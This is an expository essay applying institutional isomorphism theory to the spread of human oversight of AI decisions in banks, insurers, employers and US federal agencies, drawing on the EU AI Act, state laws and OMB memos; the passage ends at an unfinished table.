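# Institutional isomorphism and the spread of human oversight of AI among organizations

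## What human oversight is and why organizations grow alike

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the same field grow alike because they answer to the same rules, hire from the same professions and copy one another. This happens whether or not the form they share works better. American sociologists developed the idea in the late 1970s and early 1980s with schools, hospitals, publishers and broadcasters in mind. Human oversight of AI may be a newer example. Human oversight is any arrangement that gives a person the task and the power to check, change or stop what an AI system does.

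Bank lending shows this pattern. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI typically wants an employee to make or approve the final decision, and its rivals have nearly the same rule. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 and found that a "human in the loop" remained central to their processes. In credit scoring, the models supported a person's decision, though banks sometimes automated small retail loans. About half of the 13 banks had also set up dedicated AI policies or committees, according to *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, by the law firm Linklaters. Banks have this rule even as they adopt AI rapidly. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a strong rise in European banks' uses of AI between 2023 and 2024. The ECB's sample is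 small, and the banks were describing themselves to their own supervisor. Its finding covers the process on paper and doesn't show how often employees disagree with the model.

Why would competitors settle on the same arrangement? Perhaps the employee catches expensive mistakes. Perhaps the law leaves little choice: Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection* concludes from a court ruling on automated credit ratings that banks must build an element of human judgment into the decision. Supervisors lean the same way. The newsletter ECB Watch, in *AI Principles*, took from an ECB official's remarks that humans must stay in the loop and bear ultimate responsibility for all decisions, although the ECB had at that point published no guide on AI. And some of it is older than AI. Cometa, in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, places human oversight at traditional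 banks inside their credit committees, while at fintech lenders, which decide in minutes on transaction and platform data, people often see only the cases that the system escalates. Both kinds of lender grant credit, so the task alone does not dictate the reviewer. (Nor is the comparison clean, since the two differ in data and speed as well.)

### Forms of human oversight

A human in the loop must approve each decision or action before it takes effect, like a loan officer who signs off on a score. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene, like an analyst watching software that blocks suspicious card payments. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat this as a difference in kind. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarizes their taxonomy. The person in the loop is constitutive because the process yields no output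 without their contribution. The person on the loop is corrective because they are outside the default causal chain but can prevent, modify or override its output. One practical consequence is that people notice when the loan officer is ill because the loans stop, but they may not notice when the analyst stops paying attention because the software keeps running.

Review can also come later. On appeal, a person reviews a decision only after someone affected by it objects, so the safeguard depends on people knowing they can object. Periodic review of logs does not require a complaint. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, for instance, tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers well after the students had received them.

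Finally, an organization can name a person who answers for the system without reviewing individual decisions. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in command" for arrangements where people keep the final say even when the AI performs autonomously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related role, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

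These arrangements fail in different ways. Approving each decision is the strongest control and the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing aggregates works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The same work calls approval of each action impossible "by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. Nobody can approve every action in such a task, but the claim seems too strong because a person can still approve the few that move money or delete records.

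People use the terms for human oversight loosely, which matters for a theory of how organizations copy each other. *AI and Human Oversight* defines the human in the loop by active involvement and real-time feedback, without requiring prior approval, and reserves the human on the loop for low-risk systems. Two firms can therefore both report a human in the loop when one firm's employee can veto decisions and the other's can only comment on them. Copying the label is easier than copying the authority and working hours behind it. All forms of oversight share a human-authority norm, the shared expectation that people, not machines, make or answer for consequential decisions.

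### Formal structure as ceremony

Most theorists before 1977 explained an organization's formal structure (its offices, positions and programs, and the policies that tie them to goals) by its usefulness. On the standard account, which goes back to Max Weber, organizations with a rational formal structure coordinate complex work better and so outcompete others. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed out that this assumes organizations run according to their formal structure, and that researchers kept finding otherwise. People broke rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection systems were so vague that they coordinated very little. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, better coordination cannot be the whole reason it spread.

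Meyer and Rowan argued instead that organizations adopt structures because others expect them to. Modern societies hold many "rationalized myths", their term for beliefs that a certain office, profession or procedure is the proper technical means to some end. A myth in this sense can be true, but people take it for granted regardless of evidence about results, and no single organization can opt out of it. An organization that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders judge it to be acting properly, and this brings it customers, funds and protection from blame. An organization that omits the structure can be accused of negligence and face insurance and liability costs.

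The paper gives the example of No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner against charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Another example is econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads. They reassure investors beforehand and, if the plan fails, let managers show that they followed a prudent procedure. A human reviewer can protect a bank in the same way. If a refusal that an AI system recommended turns out to be discriminatory, the employee's signature is evidence that somebody looked at the decision.

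Meyer and Rowan described a continuum in how much organizations depend on ceremony. At one end, outsiders can judge the output, and organizations survive by being efficient. At the other, outsiders cannot judge the output, so they judge whether the procedures look right. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in law more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate. Lending falls somewhere between, because a bank finds out which borrowers default but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. By this logic, human review of refusals is more likely to become ceremonial than human review of approvals, because only approvals have outcomes that can show the reviewer was wrong.

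The structures that organizations are expected to adopt cost money, and general rules fit particular cases badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that an organization loses support or legitimacy if it refuses the expected structure, cuts itself off from outsiders, admits openly that the structure does not work, or promises reform. The stable solution is decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice (or, in later usage, between the practice and its stated purpose). Staff do the work informally while the structure stays in place for outsiders to see. Close inspection would then do damage because it "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

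Organizations rely on good faith instead of inspection. Managers assume that employees do their jobs properly, employees assume the same of each other, and outsiders accept these assumptions. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies take credentials and categories at face value because checking is less comfortable and less certain than trusting.

Applied to AI, this reasoning leads to a testable prediction about the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. We would expect an organization that keeps reviewers mainly for legitimacy to be reluctant to collect this figure, and the bodies that oversee the organization to be slow to ask for it. The override rate is the simplest measure of whether reviewers have any effect, though a low rate proves little by itself because the model may simply be good.

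Meyer and Rowan did not accuse anyone of fraud. They thought that displays of confidence commit people to making things work behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. Their argument rests on illustrations, and it ends by suggesting studies for others to run, including an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections.

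### The field and the three pressures

Meyer and Rowan explained why an organization comes to match the expectations around it, and DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations come to match each other. The title refers to Weber's image of bureaucracy as an "iron cage", so effective that nobody can escape it. Weber thought market competition drove the spread of bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since taken over that role, with a paradoxical result: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them."

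DiMaggio and Powell located isomorphism in the organizational field, which is the set of organizations that make up one recognized area of activity, including producers, customers, suppliers, regulators and professional bodies. In lending, the field includes banks, borrowers, credit bureaus, software vendors, the ECB and the associations that certify risk managers. A field is wider than an industry, and much of the pressure to grow alike comes from members outside the industry.

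The pressure takes three forms. Coercive pressure comes from law or from organizations that one depends on, and it can be informal. Normative pressure comes from professions, through training, credentials, standards and hiring. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when it is unclear what works. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell had watched at first hand, the New York public television station WNET. The Reagan administration had cut the government money the station relied on, which pushed it to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its small autonomous departments with a top-down organization, to "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern". It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. WNET faced all three pressures more or less at once. The same is probably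 true of a bank whose supervisor expects a human reviewer, whose credit officers learned to work by committee, and whose managers do not know how much checking an AI model needs.

Competition can make organizations alike too, and DiMaggio and Powell kept that process separate. In competitive selection, organizations converge because less efficient ones lose out. Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture at the University of Bergen that shares the old paper's title, boiled the difference down to a set of conditions. If competition is fierce and survival depends on performance, organizations in the same niche will become similar anyway. If it is not, they may still become similar, provided that they belong to a well-structured field and that at least one further condition holds:

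- they face common sources of formal or informal regulation (coercive);
- success is ambiguous or hard to predict (mimetic);
- they are sites of active professional projects or subject to certification (normative).

The use of reviewers who reliably catch costly errors would thus spread among banks through competition, without any help from regulators or professions. The use of reviewers who catch nothing should survive only where competition is weak enough, or institutional pressure strong enough, to sustain the expense. The uniformity of the 13 banks is consistent with either explanation. Explaining it requires identifying the pressure that produced it, not just citing "isomorphism". Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that many researchers have cited isomorphism as the cause of a practice's spread, although the original theory treats it as a possible outcome.

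DiMaggio and Powell offered twelve hypotheses about where the pressures bite hardest. Four of them matter most for human review of AI.

| Hypothesis of 1983 | Prediction for human review of AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The more an organization depends on another, the more it comes to resemble it. | Firms that need one regulator's licence or one large customer's contracts adopt the form of review that this party favors. | Dependent and independent firms review AI decisions in the same way. |
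| The less certain the link between means and ends, the more an organization models itself on those it sees as successful. | Where nobody can measure what a reviewer adds, firms copy the practice of admired firms, even if that practice is to have no reviewer. | Firms set the amount of review by their own error data, whatever admired firms do. |
| The more an organization relies on academic credentials in choosing managers and staff, the more it resembles others in its field. | Firms that hire risk and compliance staff with the same degrees end up with the same review procedures. | Procedures vary as much among these firms as among the rest. |
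| The fewer visible alternative models a field has, the faster its organizations converge. | Approval by a person spreads fast while it is the only arrangement that firms can see and name. | Fields with many well-known arrangements converge just as quickly. |

The prediction about dependence departs slightly from DiMaggio and Powell's original. They predicted that a dependent organization would come to resemble the one it depends on, but a regulator can require other organizations to have human reviewers without employing any itself.

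The prediction about uncertainty matters most because it has no built-in direction. Law and professional norms, where they favor human review at all, push organizations to keep the person, while imitation pushes them toward whatever admired firms do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical model of when organizations replace people with AI, makes a similar distinction. It represents coercive pressure as the weight on compliance risk and normative pressure as the weight on reputational risk, since departing from professionally approved practice reduces an organization's legitimacy. It treats mimetic pressure as a source of cascades in which a whole industry adopts AI. This mapping is an assumption with no data behind it, but it shows how one theory can explain both the spread of human review and its disappearance.

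### What the authors would now change

That flexibility is also a weakness, as DiMaggio and Powell know. Forty years later they returned to the paper in an essay, "The Iron Cage Redux" (2023), much of which covers where the ideas came from and how readers received them. The most useful passage here, as Harrison reports it, likens consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the legendary American planter, because they spread "a few organizational models throughout the land". This adds a cause to the hypothesis about visible models: a field may have few of them because the same few advisers sell to everyone in it.

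Powell was blunter in the Bergen lecture, where he listed what he and DiMaggio would say if a journal sent them the 1983 paper to review today. He conceded that coercive isomorphism sounds like resource dependence, the older theory that organizations do what the holders of their resources want. The objection is a strong one for AI. If a bank keeps a loan officer in the loop because its regulator can penalize it, resource dependence explains its conduct without any appeal to legitimacy. Legitimacy is needed as an explanation only when organizations keep human reviewers though no particular party can force them to.

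He also said that the theory doesn't explain how practices end. The 1983 paper is about how practices spread, but something else may have to end before a new process can become established. In deinstitutionalization, an established practice loses its legitimacy and organizations abandon it. For example, automated lending can become normal only if lending without a human signature stops looking reckless.

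Powell asked what happens when the three mechanisms conflict, for example when different groups of professionals clash. Compliance officers and data scientists in the same bank may well have learned opposite lessons about whether a person improves on a model's score. He also asked when organizations look to the leaders of their field and when they look to their peers. A regional bank that looks to its peers sees credit committees, but if it looks to a fast-growing fintech lender, it sees a system that involves a person only in exceptional cases.

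### Three possible outcomes

The human-authority norm could spread as a ritual, with organizations converging on reviews that people carry out and record but that have little power to change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise independent judgment. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies the 1983 theory to documents that people produce with AI and predicts this split between formal procedure and actual work. It expects peer organizations in high-stakes sectors to standardize their verification gates, approval chains and audit procedures while the underlying work stays as varied as before. The paper has not observed this happening.

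The norm could instead become a professional standard, as the duties of auditors and pharmacists have. Some occupation would claim the review of AI decisions as its own and defend that claim through training, licensing and the threat of disgrace for members who sign without looking. Observers could distinguish this from ritual because employers would give reviewers the time and authority to refuse, and would test whether they use them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends roughly this in place of nominal claims about a human in the loop.

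The norm could also fail to spread, or retreat, because firms copy leaders who automate. Practitioners already expect some movement in that direction. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, described building confidence in the system until "we can incrementally release the human". The exception was defence surveillance, where national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions and so blocks that shift however capable the technology becomes.

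A single organization could show all three outcomes at once. The banks that the ECB met already treat some small retail loans differently from the rest of their lending, and the theory allows a bank to apply a real standard of human oversight to mortgages, review car loans only as a formality, and fully automate overdraft decisions.

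## Laws, regulators and customers that require a human decision

Coercive pressure usually begins with a rule that names a human role. Firms subject to the rule assign someone to that role, regulators and customers ask for proof, and the firms write the demand into their supplier contracts. Most of this can consist of paperwork, and the reviewer's power depends on the wording of the rule and the kind of proof requested.

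### The role that the EU AI Act creates

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides human oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system, like a bank that buys credit-scoring software. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement.

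Article 14 deals with design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
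- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this is compatible with a human on the loop. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Its list of abilities supports that reading, but the article grants them only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to argue for less.

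Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification (software that recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

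The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

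Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources, so two banks could comply with different arrangements. A bank can also meet the general duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules that financial law already sets. Supervisors of European banks already seem to expect a human reviewer, judging by the ECB's workshops. Once Article 26 also applies, it will be hard to tell whether a given bank's arrangement resulted from the article or from banking supervision.

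Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or an acceptable override rate. A regulator might be able to calculate the override rate from the logs if the system records what reviewers did with its recommendations, but neither article requires a deployer to do so. Meyer and Rowan's theory led us to expect this reluctance to measure oversight.

### The postponement and what firms did next

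The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software for recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

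Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites the regulation's recitals, which attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so firms should not plan on a further extension.

The delay also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 regardless. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, using hiring software as an example. If a company sells such a system before December 2027 and never substantially alters it, the system may stay outside the Act indefinitely. In April 2026, before the Omnibus passed, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member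 of the European Parliament, predicted that this would give companies an incentive to launch early, especially with riskier systems, which carry the most obligations.

Nobody seems to have counted how many firms shelved their oversight plans once the deadline moved. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief among banks. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, described the postponement as urgently needed and said it gave companies more legal certainty. Firms that welcomed the delay may have carried on as before or stopped all work until 2027.

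Many firms may have had little compliance work to shelve when the AI Act was delayed. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about their companies' readiness for the Act. Four in ten said their organizations were experimenting with implementation or adapting their processes, and 27% said theirs systematically monitored developments. Only one organization had fully implemented internal requirements and was monitoring them. Almost half of the respondents put current work on obligations such as the AI Act and data protection law at less than 10 hours a month. They expected the effort to grow substantially once the Act fully applied, which suggests that delaying the Act also delays the work. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about European business as a whole, and the paper did not survey the same firms again after the delay.

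Part of the problem was that firms did not know what would count as compliance. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* that the Act's text is very broad and defines outcomes, while the missing standards are supposed to give organizations a clear list of things to do. Some guidance does exist, including the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, which has more than 30 pages on Article 14 alone.

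Without a settled standard, firms tend to offer whatever proof they already have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams asked about the duty to assign human oversight point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who holds the role, but not whether that person has the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, or whether they have ever stopped anything.

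Organizations that already kept human reviewers because of other pressures, such as the banks in the ECB's workshops, probably did not remove them because of the delay. We expect the delay to matter more for a company that sells hiring software, has no financial supervisor and was planning its first oversight role because of the Act.

### Questionnaires and contracts

A company like that may still come under pressure from its customers. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that AI vendors outside the EU will often first encounter the Act through a buyer's list of questions. The buyer has to explain to its own board or risk department why it can purchase, use and renew the system. Contract renewals and vendor-risk reviews stay on schedule even when an amending law moves the legal deadline. Sharma founded a company in this line of work and offers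 no data, so it is unknown how many buyers kept asking.

The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about dependence. If a German bank wants a screen that lets a loan officer reverse a score, a vendor in India or the United States has a commercial reason to build one. The vendor probably offers the same screen to its other customers, including those in countries where the law doesn't require a human decision.

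The Act itself relies partly on contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may draw up voluntary model terms for these agreements, and the terms must be available free of charge, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows from the consolidated text. The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so for now firms write such terms because they want them or because the other side insists.

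*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, whether a human fallback is real "is settled, if at all, by contract". The wording of the contract therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a bank's contract requires a company that screens loan applications for it to "maintain appropriate human oversight". The company can comply by naming an employee. A stronger clause would give that employee authority to reverse any recommendation, cap the number of cases per hour, and let the bank inspect how often reversals happen. It would also cost more, and a buyer that mainly needs a document for its own files, rather than evidence that the oversight works, has little reason to pay for it.

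The split between provider and deployer makes this worse. The provider can truthfully state that its product has an override button, and the deployer that it has appointed someone to press it. Each then roughly meets the requirements in the other's questionnaire, even if the appointed person gets 400 cases a day.

### Nine UK finance firms

*Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) provides evidence on what older rules do in the United Kingdom. McGee interviewed nine practitioners, each from a different UK financial organization, between June and August 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The firms included asset managers, an investment bank, a hedge fund and financial advisers, and the interviews lasted between 36 and 75 minutes.

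One of the nine firms had decided against using AI because its existing models were transparent and worked well. The other eight had some form of human oversight, either a human in the loop or people who audited the system's outputs. Interviewees called it a first line of defence against errors. They were also reluctant to let AI act autonomously or its outputs reach clients without a person in between.

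The firms had arrived at this in two ways. Four had added AI to models or processes they already ran and left their risk management as it was. A developer at one asset manager said that opaque models had been around for 30 years and that "human overrides have always been in place". The other four used AI for new purposes, such as checking financial advice or summarizing client calls, and reorganized human oversight around the new systems. Some firms held risk audits more often, others formed teams of developers and risk experts, and two adopted tools or protocols to make models easier to explain.

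McGee attributes the convergence partly to coercive isomorphism. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK and other jurisdictions made accountability in finance mandatory to varying degrees, and interviewees said that human oversight helped their firms meet those demands. The developer quoted above said that whoever holds the regulatory licence is responsible for what the black box does. This gives a licensed firm good reason to want a person between the model and the decision. McGee also says that regulation explains only part of the pattern and that other internal and external factors must contribute, though the interviews did not provide enough evidence to identify them.

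This is a reasonable reading of a very small study. The sample had one person per firm, none of whom worked in a risk team, and McGee thought nine interviews were unlikely to have covered everything there was to learn. None of the firms used AI for high-risk purposes, where human review matters most and would cost the most to do properly. Oversight also appears nearly universal partly because the category is broad enough to include both a trader who can cancel an order and an auditor who reads a sample of outputs afterwards.

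A bigger difficulty is that every firm in the study worked under broadly the same financial regulation, so we can't tell whether less regulated firms would also have adopted human oversight because they found it useful. The interviewees thought that oversight caught errors, as competitive selection would predict, but four said that people can be fooled by outputs that are convincing and wrong. The best evidence for the coercive explanation is that interviewees brought up accountability themselves, but overrides were in place long before anybody wrote rules about AI, which is the strongest evidence against it.

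### One rule in several states

Legislatures also copy one another, so laws can require firms in many places to give a person the same role within a year or two. US health insurance is a clear example. Insurers commonly decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, a process called utilization review, and many use software to help.

California's SB 1120, which the governor signed in September 2024, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, so the medical profession helped write a legal duty that protects its members'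 role.

At least four states passed related laws in 2025. Maryland's HB 820 is the closest to the Californian text, with nearly the same list of safeguards, including a ban on decisions based solely on data about groups of patients. Nebraska also borrowed the phrase about denying, delaying or modifying care for its LB 77, but attached it to a weaker rule. Texas (SB 815) and Arizona (HB 2175) chose their own wording.

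| Law | In force from | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed clinician decides. |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care. |
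| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. |

These small differences in wording could matter a great deal to an insurer. Under a "sole basis" rule, a doctor who glances at the software's recommendation and agrees with it has arguably supplied a second basis. The Texas wording is stricter because it also covers software that makes part of the decision, but it isn't clear when a recommendation that a doctor reads and accepts counts as part of making the decision. Arizona's law requires the doctor to exercise independent medical judgment, which is probably closer to what legislators intended but is also the hardest thing for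 a regulator to check.

The legislatures may have imitated one another, although the shared wording could also come from a common template or from medical associations that lobby in several states. For insurers, the isomorphism is coercive. An insurer that operates in all five states may find it simpler to send every denial to a clinician than to run a different procedure for each law. That would spread the norm of human authority to states without such a law, but the laws are too recent to show whether insurers are doing this. None of the laws prescribes how long the clinician must spend on a case.

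### When a nominal reviewer takes a firm outside the rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. Unlike the medical-necessity laws, which require a human decision, it uses the human role in a decision to limit which tools it covers. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

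The law applies only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. So an employer whose recruiter considers the score along with a résumé and an interview can conclude that a human decides and that the law does not apply.

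The employer decides for itself whether it is in scope and does not have to announce its decision. It has an incentive to decide that it is out of scope, because it then avoids the cost of an audit and the risk of publishing evidence that its tool disadvantages a group. A recruiter who reviews every recommendation protects the employer from both, even if the recruiter follows the tool nearly every time. A low override rate might suggest that the tool is making the decision, so the employer also has a reason not to measure the rate.

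Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers complied in the law's first months. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to candidates from 13.

The low count does not prove that the rest broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, some may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition, and some may have ignored their duties. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart because in each case there is no document to see, a condition the study calls "null compliance". The study also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio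 below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided not to publish them.

Those figures describe the law's early days. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two. Few complaints are to be expected, since candidates who never get a notice have no way of knowing that a tool scored them. The auditors' cases remain "potential" because, as the students also found, whether the law applies to a firm depends on how its recruiters use the score, which outsiders rarely see.

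European law has had a similar gap. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm could try to avoid the restriction by adding a person and calling the decision human. The 2023 court ruling on credit ratings that Esade discusses narrowed the gap. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if someone at the lender formally decides.

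The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, open for consultation until June 2026, take a similar approach. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that a high-risk system stays in that class if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output. This is a better test than New York's because it depends on the reviewer's actual power. It would cover a system whose software does not let a clerk change a score. It is less clear how it would apply when a loan officer is free to overturn any score but has not done so in two years.

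## Human oversight in government agencies

Government agencies write many of the rules that push firms toward human oversight, and they face such rules themselves. The theory implies that they will conform more readily than firms. DiMaggio and Powell included centralized resources and ambiguous goals among the conditions that make organizations grow alike, and a typical agency meets both. Its money and authority come from one government, and an immigration office, for example, has no agreed measure of output comparable to a bank's profit. Competitive selection is also weak, because an agency whose reviewers catch nothing does not lose its work to a rival that saved the expense of review.

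Scholars had long treated the state as a source of pressure on firms and nonprofits, and had only occasionally studied government agencies as targets of it. In *Institutional Isomorphism and Public Sector Organizations*, Frumkin and Galaskiewicz (2004) compared the three sectors using the National Organizations Survey of US workplaces. They found government organizations more susceptible to coercive, normative and mimetic pressure than businesses and nonprofits, where the effects were more sporadic. This supports the theory of institutional isomorphism, though a survey can show only that pressure and structure are correlated, and the data predate agencies' current uses of AI. The data also provide little evidence about whether staff work the way the structure implies.

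### One superior and two memos

The US federal government is a good place to look for conformity because dozens of agencies receive the same instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their budgets and management. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required each agency to designate a chief AI officer within 60 days and set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including testing, impact assessment and additional human oversight of decisions with significant effects. Agencies had until December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using any AI that did not comply, though they could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

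President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but OMB kept much of the earlier structure in its replacement memo, M-25-21, that April. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and offer appeals and a way to give feedback. They must still provide human oversight, along with a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm.

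Agencies had a year to comply or safely discontinue the use. When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that didn't comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the risk management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or into retirement, which exempted those four. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, so they no longer needed the safeguards. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

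Agencies rarely used formal waivers. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a chief AI officer can waive a practice after determining in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop described one waiver in use, which exempted a tool at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons learned, and it received the waiver although the department had not classed it as high-impact.

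The small number of waivers does not show that agencies found the practices easy to follow. A waiver records that an agency is skipping a safeguard, whereas a lower classification removes the obligation. Pilots can also be exempt if they meet the conditions listed in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, including limits on scale and duration.

### What the inventories report

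Each year, agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 edition covers 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The inventory doesn't show how many high-impact uses have human oversight because OMB did not ask for that information. In its template, OMB asked whether operators receive sufficient training and whether the use has "an appropriate fail-safe", which could be a person with a stop button or software that shuts itself down.

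AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's data, shows that agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and one in progress for 81. They marked the fail-safe question as not applicable for 10 and left it blank for 317. Those blanks don't necessarily violate the requirement, since only deployed uses have to answer. The tally probably also omits the VA's April update. If most of the VA's 90 deployed uses had reported a fail-safe, the total would be well above 37.

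Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards, counting those still "in process" as lacking. This figure measures documentation rather than practice, since an agency may have trained its operators without recording it, or filled in the field without training anyone.

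Agencies also differ widely in how many of their uses they consider high-impact, as AI Analytics' counts for six of them show.

| Agency | Reported AI uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
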